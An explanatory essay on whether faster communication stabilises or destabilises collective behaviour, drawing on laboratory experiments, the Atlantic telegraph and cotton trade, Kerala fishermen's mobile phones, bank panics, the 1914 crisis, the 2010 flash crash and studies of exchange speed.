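Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied the timing of contact instead of the network. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map and had 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds each. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every attempt, in others only after every third attempt, and in the rest never.

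| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact, after adjustment for differences such as the map. Their average route was about as good as that of groups with constant contact and better than that of groups with none. Even the leading player in a group improved most when contact resumed after a break, because the others' routes, though longer, contained useful pieces.

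The advantage disappeared when players could reload their own best route with a click. All three kinds of group then found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials, because players explored less. Bernstein and colleagues did not expect breaks to help with simple problems or with tasks that need only coordination. A flood warning is closer to those cases, since people gain little from exploring alternatives to accurate information.

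Sparse contact can even preserve mistakes. *Coordination under local and noisy information* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups with shared goals had to agree on the correct action from unreliable local information. They succeeded less often in larger networks with fewer local connections and unevenly distributed information, where pockets of people held on to false beliefs. By contrast, *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) placed groups of 24 people in five different networks and found no significant effect on how much they contributed to a common fund.

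### The beer game

Supply-chain experiments test delay more directly. In the beer game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for teaching, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they receive the beer due, ship what their customer ordered, record any shortage as a backlog, and order more from their supplier. A crate in stock costs 50 cents a week and a crate of backlog costs $1. Players see their own stock and incoming orders but cannot discuss them. Customers buy four crates a week, then eight from the fifth week.

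The table compares two retailers who each want 12 crates of beer in stock and wait four weeks for every order. The forgetful retailer orders the week's sales of eight crates plus any shortfall from the 12, ignoring beer already on its way. The careful retailer counts that beer too, and aims for 12 crates in stock and four weeks' sales on order. Sales double in week 1, and negative stock means a backlog.

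| Week | Forgetful: stock | Forgetful: order | Careful: stock | Careful: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The forgetful retailer orders the same missing crates again every week and ends up with 40 too many. If orders took only one week to arrive, the same rule would bring stock back to 12 in week 2 and keep it there. The delay is what makes the rule harmful, as in the equation for delayed correction.

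In the full game, one player's excess orders become the next player's demand. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) analysed 11 games with 44 players. Customer demand never exceeded eight crates, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 possible with a good ordering rule. Sterman estimated that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had on order.

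In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told players in advance how customer demand would vary, and orders still swung more at each step up the supply chain. Letting players see everyone's stock reduced the swings but did not eliminate them, and it helped the players furthest from the customer most. In *Supply Chain Decision Making*, Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004) found that shorter order and delivery times reduced costs. Sharing retail sales figures did not always help, because constantly changing figures could distract players from the orders they had to fill.

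These experiments come close to isolating the effect of speed, since they vary the delay while keeping the shock the same. But shorter delivery times help correct a shortage sooner, whereas faster information in a bank run may also spread alarm.

### Bank runs in the laboratory

In a laboratory bank run, volunteers decide whether to withdraw a deposit or wait. Waiting pays more if enough others wait, but the bank fails if too many withdraw. *Do Social Networks Prevent or Promote Bank Runs?* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García, 2014) reports an experiment in which three depositors decided one after another, with differences in who could see whom. Depositors who knew that others would see their choice were more likely to leave their money in. Those who saw someone else withdraw were more likely to withdraw. Letting depositors see each other's choices can therefore prevent a run or start one,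 depending on what the first depositor does.

Garratt and Keister (2009), in *Bank Runs as Coordination Failures*, gave some depositors one chance to withdraw and others several. Those with several chances were more likely to withdraw. This is some evidence that technology that lets people reconsider more often could make runs more likely, even if the bank is no weaker. But Schotter and Yorulmazer (2009), in *On the Dynamics and Severity of Bank Runs*, found that depositors were more willing to hold off withdrawing when they expected to learn more as the crisis developed.

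Panic can also pass between banks. Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2014), in *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions*, showed depositors how many people had withdrawn from another bank. More withdrawals there could start a run on the depositors' own bank, even when the two banks' finances were unrelated, but fewer withdrawals later did not stop it. Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu (2017), in *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion*, found contagion only when depositors knew that the banks had economic links. The experiments disagree about whether people react to withdrawals from an unrelated bank, which matters for how far a fast rumour could spread.

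Very small banks are also more likely than large ones to fail by chance. Suppose each depositor independently has a 30% chance of withdrawing, and a bank fails if more than half do. A bank with five depositors would fail about 16% of the time, while one with 1,000 would almost never fail unless depositors influenced each other. But a group of five is too small for a long chain of withdrawals, or for the rare large cascades in Watts's simulations.

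These games are short, have small stakes, and include no central bank that can lend during a run. They can show that seeing one withdrawal causes another, but not whether a real run would outpace the people trying to stop it.

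## Markets before and after the telegraph and the mobile phone

Some of the clearest evidence on the effects of faster news outside the laboratory comes from markets that gained a new communication technology suddenly, while their traders and goods stayed much the same. Two examples are a telegraph cable laid in 1866 and mobile phone masts built around 2000. In both cases, prices in different places moved closer together.

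### Cotton and the Atlantic cable

In the 1860s, merchants bought American cotton in New York, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it there to cotton mills. They had to guess what the mills would pay when the cotton arrived. News of Liverpool prices usually took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. From 28 July 1866, a transatlantic telegraph cable carried it in about one day.

In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) compared the year before the cable with the year after. Newspapers in both cities printed the daily price of the same grade of cotton, and the New York Times also listed shipments to Liverpool and their freight costs. The newspapers also reported when news of foreign prices had left the other port, so Steinwender could work out how old the latest news was on each of 604 working days.

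| | Year before the cable | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest Liverpool news (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
| Average price gap, Liverpool minus New York (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of the price gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Average exports per day (bales) | 460 | 632 | +37% |
| Variance of daily exports (thousands of bales, squared) | 0.29 | 0.62 | +114% |

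An episode in 1865 shows how the gaps arose. Around 30 September, the Liverpool cotton price rose by 12% in two days. The next ship to reach New York, on 2 October, carried prices from 23 September, so New York merchants learned of the rise only on 9 October. That day, the New York price jumped and the merchants shipped an unusually large amount of cotton.

This is a good test of speed for two reasons. First, merchants could not have planned around the date, because engineers had tried for almost ten years to lay a lasting cable, and one attempt in 1858 had worked for only three weeks. Second, newsrooms at both exchanges gave merchants foreign prices for free, so the cable mainly changed when merchants learned the prices, not which merchants learned them.

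Other things also changed between the two years. The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, and in May 1866 the threat of war between Austria and Prussia made exporting unprofitable for about four weeks. Steinwender left out those weeks and allowed for transport costs and the supply of cotton, and still found that the variance of the price gap fell by about 90%.

Weather and broken cables delayed news more on some days than on others, which allowed a further check. Across all the days, each extra day of delay was associated with about 23% more variance in the price gap. Much of that association comes from the arrival of the cable itself. When Steinwender controlled for the cable, the figure was 15%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points, so this check supports the main result only weakly.

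Traders also reacted more strongly to fresher news. A 1% rise in the latest known Liverpool price raised the New York price by about 0.43% before the cable and about 0.73% after it. In the equations for delayed correction, a stronger reaction can cancel the benefit of a shorter delay, but this did not happen in the cotton trade, perhaps because the delay shrank far more than the reaction grew.

### Why steadier prices meant less steady trade

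Cotton exports varied much more after the cable, but that is a poor measure of instability, because exports also vary more when merchants match supply to demand. Suppose Liverpool's mills need 100 bales a day in some months and 300 in others. Merchants who know only the average will ship 200 every day, leaving the mills with too little cotton in some months and too much in others. If they know the current demand, they will ship 100 or 300 as needed, and shortages and price gaps will shrink.

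Steinwender's mathematical model of the trade works the same way. Merchants ship according to the demand they expect, and with fresher news their expectations follow actual demand more closely. Average exports rise too, because merchants no longer miss periods of very high demand. When demand is very low, they ship nothing, however good their information is. Warehouses soften these effects but cannot remove them, since stocks run out if high demand lasts long enough.

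Steinwender estimated that the telegraph was worth about 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of this gain came from sending cotton at better times, and the rest from sending more of it.

Better adjustment explains only part of the extra variability in trade, though. In simulations of Steinwender's model, the variance of exports over ten-day periods rises by at most 42%, compared with 199% in the data, so something else probably added to the increase.

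### Sardines and mobile phones

On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen arrived at Badagara, a beach market in the Indian state of Kerala, and found no buyers for their sardines. They dumped their catch in the sea. At the two neighbouring markets, both within 15 kilometres, sardines cost nearly 10 rupees a kilogram and 27 buyers were about to leave without fish.

*The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) explains why this happened. Fishermen could not learn prices while at sea, and they could visit only one market a day because most closed by eight in the morning. Almost nobody could store fish overnight. Nearly all fishermen therefore sold at their local beach, even when their neighbours had also made large catches.

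Mobile phone companies extended coverage along the coast in stages, and the signal reached about 25 kilometres, far enough to cover most sardine fishing. Jensen surveyed 300 boats or groups of boats at 15 markets every Tuesday for almost five years. The table compares the averages before and after coverage reached each area.

| Area and start of coverage | Gap between highest and lowest price (rupees per kg) | Boats that sold nothing | Pairs of markets with a price gap larger than the transport cost |
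|---|---|---|---|
| Kozhikode, January 1997 | 7.60 → 1.86 | 8% → 0% | 54% → 3% |
| Kannur, July 1998 | 7.30 → 1.79 | 4% → 0% | 55% → 6% |
| Kasaragod, May 2000 | 7.60 → 2.56 | 6% → 0% | 58% → 8% |

The staggered dates allow a difference-in-differences comparison. When phones arrived around Kozhikode, the price gap there fell by 5.74 rupees. Over the same period it fell by 0.89 rupees around Kannur, which had no phones yet, so the estimated effect is 4.85 rupees. The other comparisons between areas gave estimates of 4.7 to 5.8 rupees. A change in the weather or in state policy is unlikely to explain these results, since it would have had to affect each area just as its coverage began.

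Fishermen with phones called several buyers and agreed a price before landing. About a third of boats began selling outside their home area, although they kept fishing in the same waters. Using the relationship between supply and price from before the phones, Jensen predicted that this movement of fish would reduce the price gap by 4.4 rupees, close to the measured average fall of 5.0. Jensen could not directly test whether phones had also changed how buyers or sellers colluded.

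Fishermen and consumers both gained. Fishermen's profits rose by about 9%, or 133 rupees a day, after the cost of the phones and extra fuel. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day. Boats without them still gained 97, because other boats now left crowded markets. Consumers paid about 4% less for sardines.

Jensen notes in a footnote that steadier prices made fishermen's profits more variable. Suppose a fisherman catches 200 kg on a poor day, when fish are scarce locally and the price is 10 rupees per kg, and 400 kg on a good day, when the price is 5. The fisherman earns 2,000 rupees on both days. If phones hold the price at 7 rupees, the fisherman earns 1,400 on the poor day and 2,800 on the good one. Average income rises to 2,100 rupees, but a higher price no longer makes up for a poor catch.

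Kerala is a less exact test of speed than the cotton trade. Before mobile phones, fishermen could not get prices from distant markets in time to use them. The phones gave them new information and a way to arrange sales from the sea, so Jensen's results combine the effects of speed and access.

### Would it work elsewhere?

Srinivasan and Burrell returned to northern Kerala in 2012 and conducted 80 interviews. In *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), they accepted Jensen's finding that phones had made the markets more efficient, but argued that the region was a special case.

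Fishermen on Kerala's coast once depended on financiers who advanced them money and then bought their catch at whatever price the financiers chose. By the time mobile phones arrived, cooperatives and unions had spent years weakening this system by lending money for equipment and organising auctions. Migrants who had worked in the Middle East also invested in boats. In a place where fishermen still owed their whole catch to one lender, they could use a phone to find a better price but would not be free to accept it.

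Even in northern Kerala, Srinivasan and Burrell found that price information mattered mostly to larger operators. The owners of boats with crews of 45 to 50 borrowed from investors in several ports so that they would have an auctioneer to call in each one. Smaller boats usually sold at home, because a slightly better price on a few hundred kilograms did not justify the journey.

Jensen had reported that fishermen were free to sell to anyone and had found no collusion. Srinivasan and Burrell found collusion among buyers and loans that restricted where some boats could sell. The difference may reflect changes in the eleven years since Jensen's survey, or such arrangements may be easier to discover through interviews than from price records. Either way, other regions cannot expect Kerala's results from phones alone. However, Steinwender cites studies in which mobile phones, internet kiosks and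 price-comparison websites narrowed price differences elsewhere too.

### Telegraphs, radio and bank panics

Faster news let merchants and fishermen redirect goods to places where prices were higher. Each delivery lowered the price there, so the next seller had less reason to follow. Too many boats could still rush to the same town, but fishermen who agreed a sale before landing avoided this. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives other depositors more reason to withdraw, so the results from cotton and sardines don't show whether faster news calms or worsens a panic.

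Historical evidence is less useful for understanding panics, because economists do not seem to have separated the effect of the telegraph's or telephone's speed from that of the wider connections that came with it. Wache (2023) found that new telegraph cables more than doubled the flow of capital from the United Kingdom to the countries they reached. If panics then spread more easily between the connected countries, the cause could be the faster news or the larger sums invested.

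The nearest quantitative evidence comes from radio. *The Radio and Bank Distress in the Great Depression* (Ziebarth, 2016) compared American counties by the share of households that owned a radio in 1930. Where ownership was 10 percentage points higher, bank deposits fell by 2.4 to 4.3 percentage points more between 1930 and 1933, after adjustment for local economic conditions. Counties with more radios may also have had some other weakness that Ziebarth could not measure. One check used differences in how well the ground carried radio signals and found a larger effect. Adding the share of woodland, which can block signals, gave an estimate close to the original but too uncertain to rule out chance.

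Ziebarth measured how many people the news could reach, not how fast it travelled. Depositors with radios could also guess that their neighbours had heard the news. But in Ziebarth's model of a bank run, raising radio ownership from almost zero to almost universal changes the probability of a run by only a few percentage points. Ziebarth acknowledged that the model did not look like a promising explanation for effects as large as those in the data.

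Other studies of who panicked suggest that personal and business ties mattered a great deal. In *Market Contagion*, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2000) studied Irish immigrants who used a savings bank in New York during the panics of 1854 and 1857. A depositor's social network, which depended mainly on where in Ireland they came from and where they lived in New York, was the best predictor of their behaviour. According to *Who Panics During Panics?*, neither panic began with an immediate rush of depositors. In 1854 contagion remained local, while in 1857 businessmen withdrew first and less informed customers followed.

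Greve, Kim and Teh (2016) studied the largest panic among ordinary bank customers in American history and found that runs spread more easily between communities that were close together or similar in ethnicity, religion and wealth. *Interbank Networks and the Interregional Transmission of Financial Crises* reports that in the panic of 1907, banks were more likely to restrict withdrawals in cities with direct banking links to the New York institutions at the centre of the crisis. These results help explain where panics spread, but they don't show whether the same panics would have done less damage if they had spread more slowly.

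Nineteenth-century bankers and editors worried about the speed of news. When the New York bank Jay Cooke & Co. stopped payments in 1873, telegrams quickly carried the news around the world. *Spreading fear, communicating trust* (Davies, 2013) describes how some newspapers held back certain telegrams for fear of contagion and warned readers that others contained errors. The New York banker George Opdyke used letters to answer false rumours that his own bank had stopped paying. Davies argues that the letters probably reassured people more than short, impersonal telegrams would have. If so, a slower correction can work better than a fast one when people trust it more, though Opdyke's success is only one case.

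### The telegrams of July 1914

Some historians think faster communication also made diplomacy less stable. In *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983), Stephen Kern argued that the diplomats trying to prevent the First World War were used to slower exchanges, and that telegrams and telephone calls overwhelmed them and left them too little time to think. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum of 23 July 1914 and declared war by telegram on 28 July. By 4 August, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war.

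This is an interpretation of a single crisis, and there is a good case against it. Almost four weeks passed between the assassination of the Austrian archduke and the ultimatum, so Austria-Hungary's leaders had plenty of time to reconsider. They chose the 48-hour limit themselves. They also waited until the French president had left Russia, to make it harder for the two allies to coordinate a response. Military plans added pressure, because generals feared that an enemy who mobilised first would gain an advantage. Europe's governments had also used the same telegraphs during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 without starting a general war.

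Telegrams also gave leaders chances to stop. On 29 July, the Russian tsar cancelled an order for general mobilisation after a telegram from the German emperor, but he reinstated it the next day.

Slow communication has dangers too. In June 1812, the British government announced that it would lift its restrictions on American trade, which were one of the main American grievances. Congress declared war two days later, weeks before the news could cross the Atlantic. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty in Belgium on 24 December 1814, but the armies at New Orleans had not heard of it when they fought a major battle there on 8 January 1815.

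## The 2010 flash crash and the effects of faster stock exchanges

By 2010, computers carried out much of the trading on American exchanges, and a price change in Chicago could reach New York within milliseconds. On 6 May that year, one of the most heavily traded contracts on the American stock market lost and regained 5% of its value within 36 minutes. This *flash crash* is the best-known case of a market that may have become too fast for the people in it. Studies of exchanges that became faster at other times have more mixed results.

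### Thirty-six minutes in May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were already worried about Greece's debts, and many had withdrawn their offers to buy. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes a report by the two federal regulators of American markets, the SEC and the CFTC. According to that summary, standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. A large sale would therefore lower the price more than usual.

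At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm sold at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The first buyers included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers trade very often but never hold much for long.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | E-mini price |
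|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling, and high-frequency traders build up about 3,300 contracts | Begins to fall |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of those contracts | Falls 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings | Falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds | Lowest point |
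| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | Steadies, then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's algorithm finishes | Rising rapidly |
| 3:08 | | Almost back to its earlier level |

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the price fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose by 6.4% in the next 23.

The 9% rule tied the algorithm's selling speed to trading volume, including the volume its own sales caused. High-frequency traders passed the fund's contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few investors had bought contracts to keep. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells changes hands six times within a minute, counting the first sale. The algorithm then sells another 0.54 contracts a minute later for each one it sold, and it ends up selling about twice as fast as it would if buyers kept their contracts. If each contract changed hands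 more than eleven times, the selling would keep accelerating by itself.

The five-second pause was automatic. Many traders leave *stop orders*, which are orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software halted trading when such a chain threatened to move the price too far. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning.

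A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a very large price move. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges might later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms left the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume.

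Meanwhile, sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from ordinary investors. Some could be filled only at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that trading firms posted far from the real price because a rule required them to always quote one. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

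The futures exchange stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas the share-trading firms that stopped trading took away buyers while the selling continued. A pause can therefore help or harm depending on whom it stops, although a single five-second pause is not enough evidence to tell whether E-mini prices would have recovered anyway.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts involved. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about 34% of the volume on the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, around 5% of what the fund wanted to sell. They could buy and quickly resell the fund's contracts, but would not hold more than a small share of them at once.

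High-frequency traders did not behave unusually during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how these traders' holdings rose and fell with the price from second to second while prices were falling. Their test could detect such a change, since it did so for slower *market makers*, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell.

High-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour can still make a crash worse. At each price there is a queue of buy orders, and the price falls once sellers have used up the queue. High-frequency traders were good at noticing when a queue was about to run out. They usually did about 34% of the selling into these queues, but they sold 55% of the last 100 contracts before a price fell and did only 15% of the selling at the new, lower price. On a calm day, this brings a small price change forward by a few milliseconds. When there are far more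 sellers than buyers, it makes the fall steeper and leaves slower traders with worse prices.

For this reason, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 draft that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The published version reports the unchanged trading pattern but omits this conclusion.

### Other possible causes

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the official account. It said that its markets had worked properly and that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. CME had an interest in defending its market, and volume is a poor measure of the sale's size because much of it was traders passing on the same contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The fund had sold 35,000 by then,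 which was more than the difference of about 30,000 but less than half of the selling.

The fund also sold faster during the recovery than during the fall. It sold the first 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or nearly 7,000 a minute. The speed of the sale therefore can't explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

Researchers disagree about how aggressively the fund sold. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data company Nanex believed all the fund's orders had waited for buyers, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half were *market orders*, which sell at once at the best price available. In 2016, the London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to *spoofing*, a form of market manipulation that involves placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. American authorities said that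 his orders had also added to the selling pressure on the day of the crash.

The closest comparison is an earlier sale by the same fund. Within the previous year, it had sold at least as many contracts in a day, but the first 75,000 took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on the day of the flash crash. Speed was not the only difference between the two sales, because in the earlier one people placed some of the orders by hand and the algorithms took price and time into account.

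Crashes also happened before trading was this fast. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6%, and it took more than a year to recover. The flash crash was much quicker, but it was smaller and left less lasting damage. To isolate the effect of speed, we would need to know what would have happened on 6 May 2010 with slower computers.

### Tokyo's new trading system

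Changes at other exchanges come closer to an experiment, but researchers have measured three different outcomes. *Trading costs* are what investors lose each time they buy or sell. *Ordinary volatility* is how much prices usually move. *Crash risk* is the chance of a sudden collapse like the one in 2010. A market can have low trading costs and calm prices on most days and still collapse occasionally, so low costs and low volatility don't prove that crash risk is low.

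On 4 January 2010, the Tokyo Stock Exchange replaced its trading system with a faster one called Arrowhead. Handling an order then took about two milliseconds, down from one or two seconds by one account and six by another. Jain, Jain and McInish (2016) report in *Does high-frequency trading increase systemic risk?* that high-frequency trading rose from nothing to 36% of volume.

Conrad, Wahal and Xiang (2014), in *High Frequency Quoting, Trading, and the Efficiency of Prices*, found that the same change made trading cheaper. They measured costs by the *effective spread*, twice the gap between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the best offers to buy and sell. If the midpoint is 100 yen and a buyer pays 100.05, the effective spread is 0.1 yen, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). Effective spreads in Tokyo were about 10 basis points before Arrowhead, and fell by one to two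 basis points in most parts of the trading day.

Prices also became less noisy. If a price moves at random, the variance of its changes over five minutes should be 20 times the variance over 15 seconds. If traders keep overshooting and reversing, the multiple is smaller. Conrad and colleagues divided the actual five-minute variance by 20 times the 15-second variance, so a perfectly random price would have a ratio of one. After Arrowhead, the ratio moved closer to one by 0.01 to 0.03.

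Jain and colleagues looked at Tokyo's worst days instead and found that Arrowhead had made the market more fragile. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, they report a higher risk that trouble in one stock would spread to others, that orders would suddenly disappear, and that surges of orders would clog the system. These risks grew most under extreme conditions. One of their measures, CoVaR, is how much the risk to the whole market rises when a particular stock is in distress.

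The two studies are compatible. Jain and colleagues also found that the market had become more liquid, meaning it was easier to trade without moving the price, and they thought that findings of better market quality applied in most normal periods. Faster trading may have lowered everyday costs in Tokyo while making rare crises worse. However, Jain and colleagues estimated how the market behaves under stress rather than counting crashes, and any such estimate is uncertain because extreme days are so few.

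The exchange also changed more than speed on the day it launched Arrowhead. It let firms place their own computers next to its system, reduced the minimum price step for some stocks, and allowed prices to move further before its safeguards slowed trading. Conrad and colleagues accounted for the change in price steps by studying only the 229 stocks whose steps stayed the same. But every stock in Tokyo switched to Arrowhead at once, so nobody could compare fast stocks with slow ones on the same exchange.

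### Rain between Chicago and New York

Weather provided a better test of how differences in speed between traders affect markets. Futures trade near Chicago and most American shares trade near New York. From the end of 2010, a few trading firms began sending prices between the two by microwave, which was about 30% faster than the best fibre-optic cable. Rain and snow disrupt microwaves, so in bad weather those firms had to stop trading or use the cable. Bad weather therefore slowed the fastest traders by a few milliseconds without slowing anyone else.

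*Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) found that adverse selection and trading costs fell when this happened. In a 2016 draft, Shkilko and Sokolov combined records from 83 weather stations along the route with trades in 100 *exchange-traded funds*, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. In 2011 and 2012, spells of heavy rain or snow lasted 49 minutes on average. During them, adverse selection fell by about 7%, effective spreads fell by 0.04 standard deviations, and volatility, measured as the range of prices within 15 minutes, fell by 0.12 standard deviations.

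Rain might also affect traders' moods, so Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the test using only the weather in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross but where few financial firms are based. The results were similar. Trading costs for the futures in Chicago did not change, which makes sense because traders mostly used the links to carry news from Chicago to New York.

This doesn't by itself show that slower markets are calmer. In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave company began selling the latest prices to anyone who paid for a subscription, and its rivals soon did the same. This gave many more traders very fast information. Rain no longer affected costs or volatility, because it no longer removed anyone's advantage. Adverse selection, trading costs and volatility were also lower in the three months after the change than in the three months before it, and trading volume was higher.

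Costs and volatility therefore fell both when the fastest traders slowed down and when the others caught up. Both changes narrowed the gap in speed between traders, but they had opposite effects on average speed. If speed itself had been the problem, giving more people fast access to prices should have made the market more volatile. The evidence from rain is stronger because rain came and went many times. The subscriptions arrived only once, and for every fund at the same time, so something else may have lowered costs and volatility that winter.

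The effects of faster trading also depend on who gets the speed advantage. In Sweden, the traders who paid to put their computers next to the exchange's were mainly market makers. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) cites a finding that effective spreads there fell by 2%. A market maker with faster information can correct an outdated price before someone exploits it, so it can offer better prices to everyone else.

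### Stale quotes and batch auctions

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that the rules of most exchanges create a race that market makers tend to lose, however fast they are. These exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Indriawan and colleagues explain that someone will therefore always be first, even if all traders are equally fast.

Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares of a fund at $100.01. News from Chicago then raises the value of the fund to $100.10. The offer is now a *stale quote*, and anyone who accepts it gains 9 cents a share. The market maker tries to cancel it while nine other traders try to buy. If all ten are equally fast, the cancellation has a one in ten chance of arriving first. The market maker loses $90 nine times out of ten, or $81 on average, and has to charge ordinary investors more to cover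 this.

Doubling everyone's speed would not help, because the traders would spend money on better equipment and the odds would still be nine to one. Indriawan and colleagues cite an estimate that such races accounted for 22% of the volume in the largest London shares and a third of the cost of adverse selection.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time and then matches them all at once at a single price. If the exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, the market maker's cancellation would usually arrive in time. A rival who was one millisecond faster would benefit only if the news came in the last millisecond before an auction, which would happen 1% of the time. Even if the market maker failed to cancel, the nine buyers would have to outbid each other instead of racing to be first, which would push the price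 up towards $100.10.

Batch auctions delay every trade slightly, but their purpose is to remove the value of a small head start. The argument for them is about trading costs and doesn't imply that they would have prevented the flash crash, in which the main problem was a shortage of buyers.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange did the reverse on 23 March 2020, when it switched from matching orders in auctions every five seconds to matching them continuously. If Budish, Cramton and Shim were right, adverse selection should have risen.

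The switch came as the pandemic was disrupting markets around the world, so Indriawan and colleagues matched each of Taiwan's 100 largest companies with a Korean company of similar size, trading volume and volatility. They chose Korea because both countries had faced the virus early and responded in similar ways. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, which left out the worst months of market turmoil.

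They also split the effective spread into two parts. One is adverse selection, measured by how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. The other is what remains to cover the market maker's other costs and profit.

| | Before (basis points) | After (basis points) | Estimated effect, using Korean stocks for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | 4.7 | 8.4 | +36.4% |
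| Market makers' other costs and profit | 17.7 | 15.1 | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

Adverse selection rose as the theory predicted, but other costs fell and offset much of the effect, possibly because market makers no longer had to wait five seconds to get rid of shares they didn't want. Effective spreads rose most for heavily traded stocks and did not change significantly for the least traded ones. Volatility, measured by the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, rose by 5.4%. Prices did not clearly become better at reflecting new information, the main benefit one might expect from faster trading.

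Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same switch. It reports that continuous trading reduced volatility by 18% and more than doubled the number of shares on offer near the current price. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest market makers and earns most of its money on exchanges that trade continuously, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

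Its estimate depends heavily on the comparison with Hong Kong. Volatility over two-minute intervals fell by about 5.5% in Taiwan and rose by 12.5% in Hong Kong between the year before the switch and the year after, and Citadel Securities added the two figures to get 18%. More than two thirds of the estimate therefore comes from Hong Kong, where volatility may have risen for local reasons. Hong Kong's two-minute volatility was also only about a fifth of Taiwan's at the start, so the two markets may not have been very similar. The paper gives no margins of error. It cites Indriawan and colleagues for Taiwan's place among the world's exchanges but does not mention their results.

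Both volatility figures could be correct, because prices can move more smoothly from minute to minute but range more widely over a day. The findings on heavily traded stocks are harder to reconcile, because Citadel Securities reports the largest improvement for these stocks while Indriawan and colleagues report the largest increase in costs. The comparison with individually matched Korean stocks is more convincing, although it too relies on a single switch during a pandemic.

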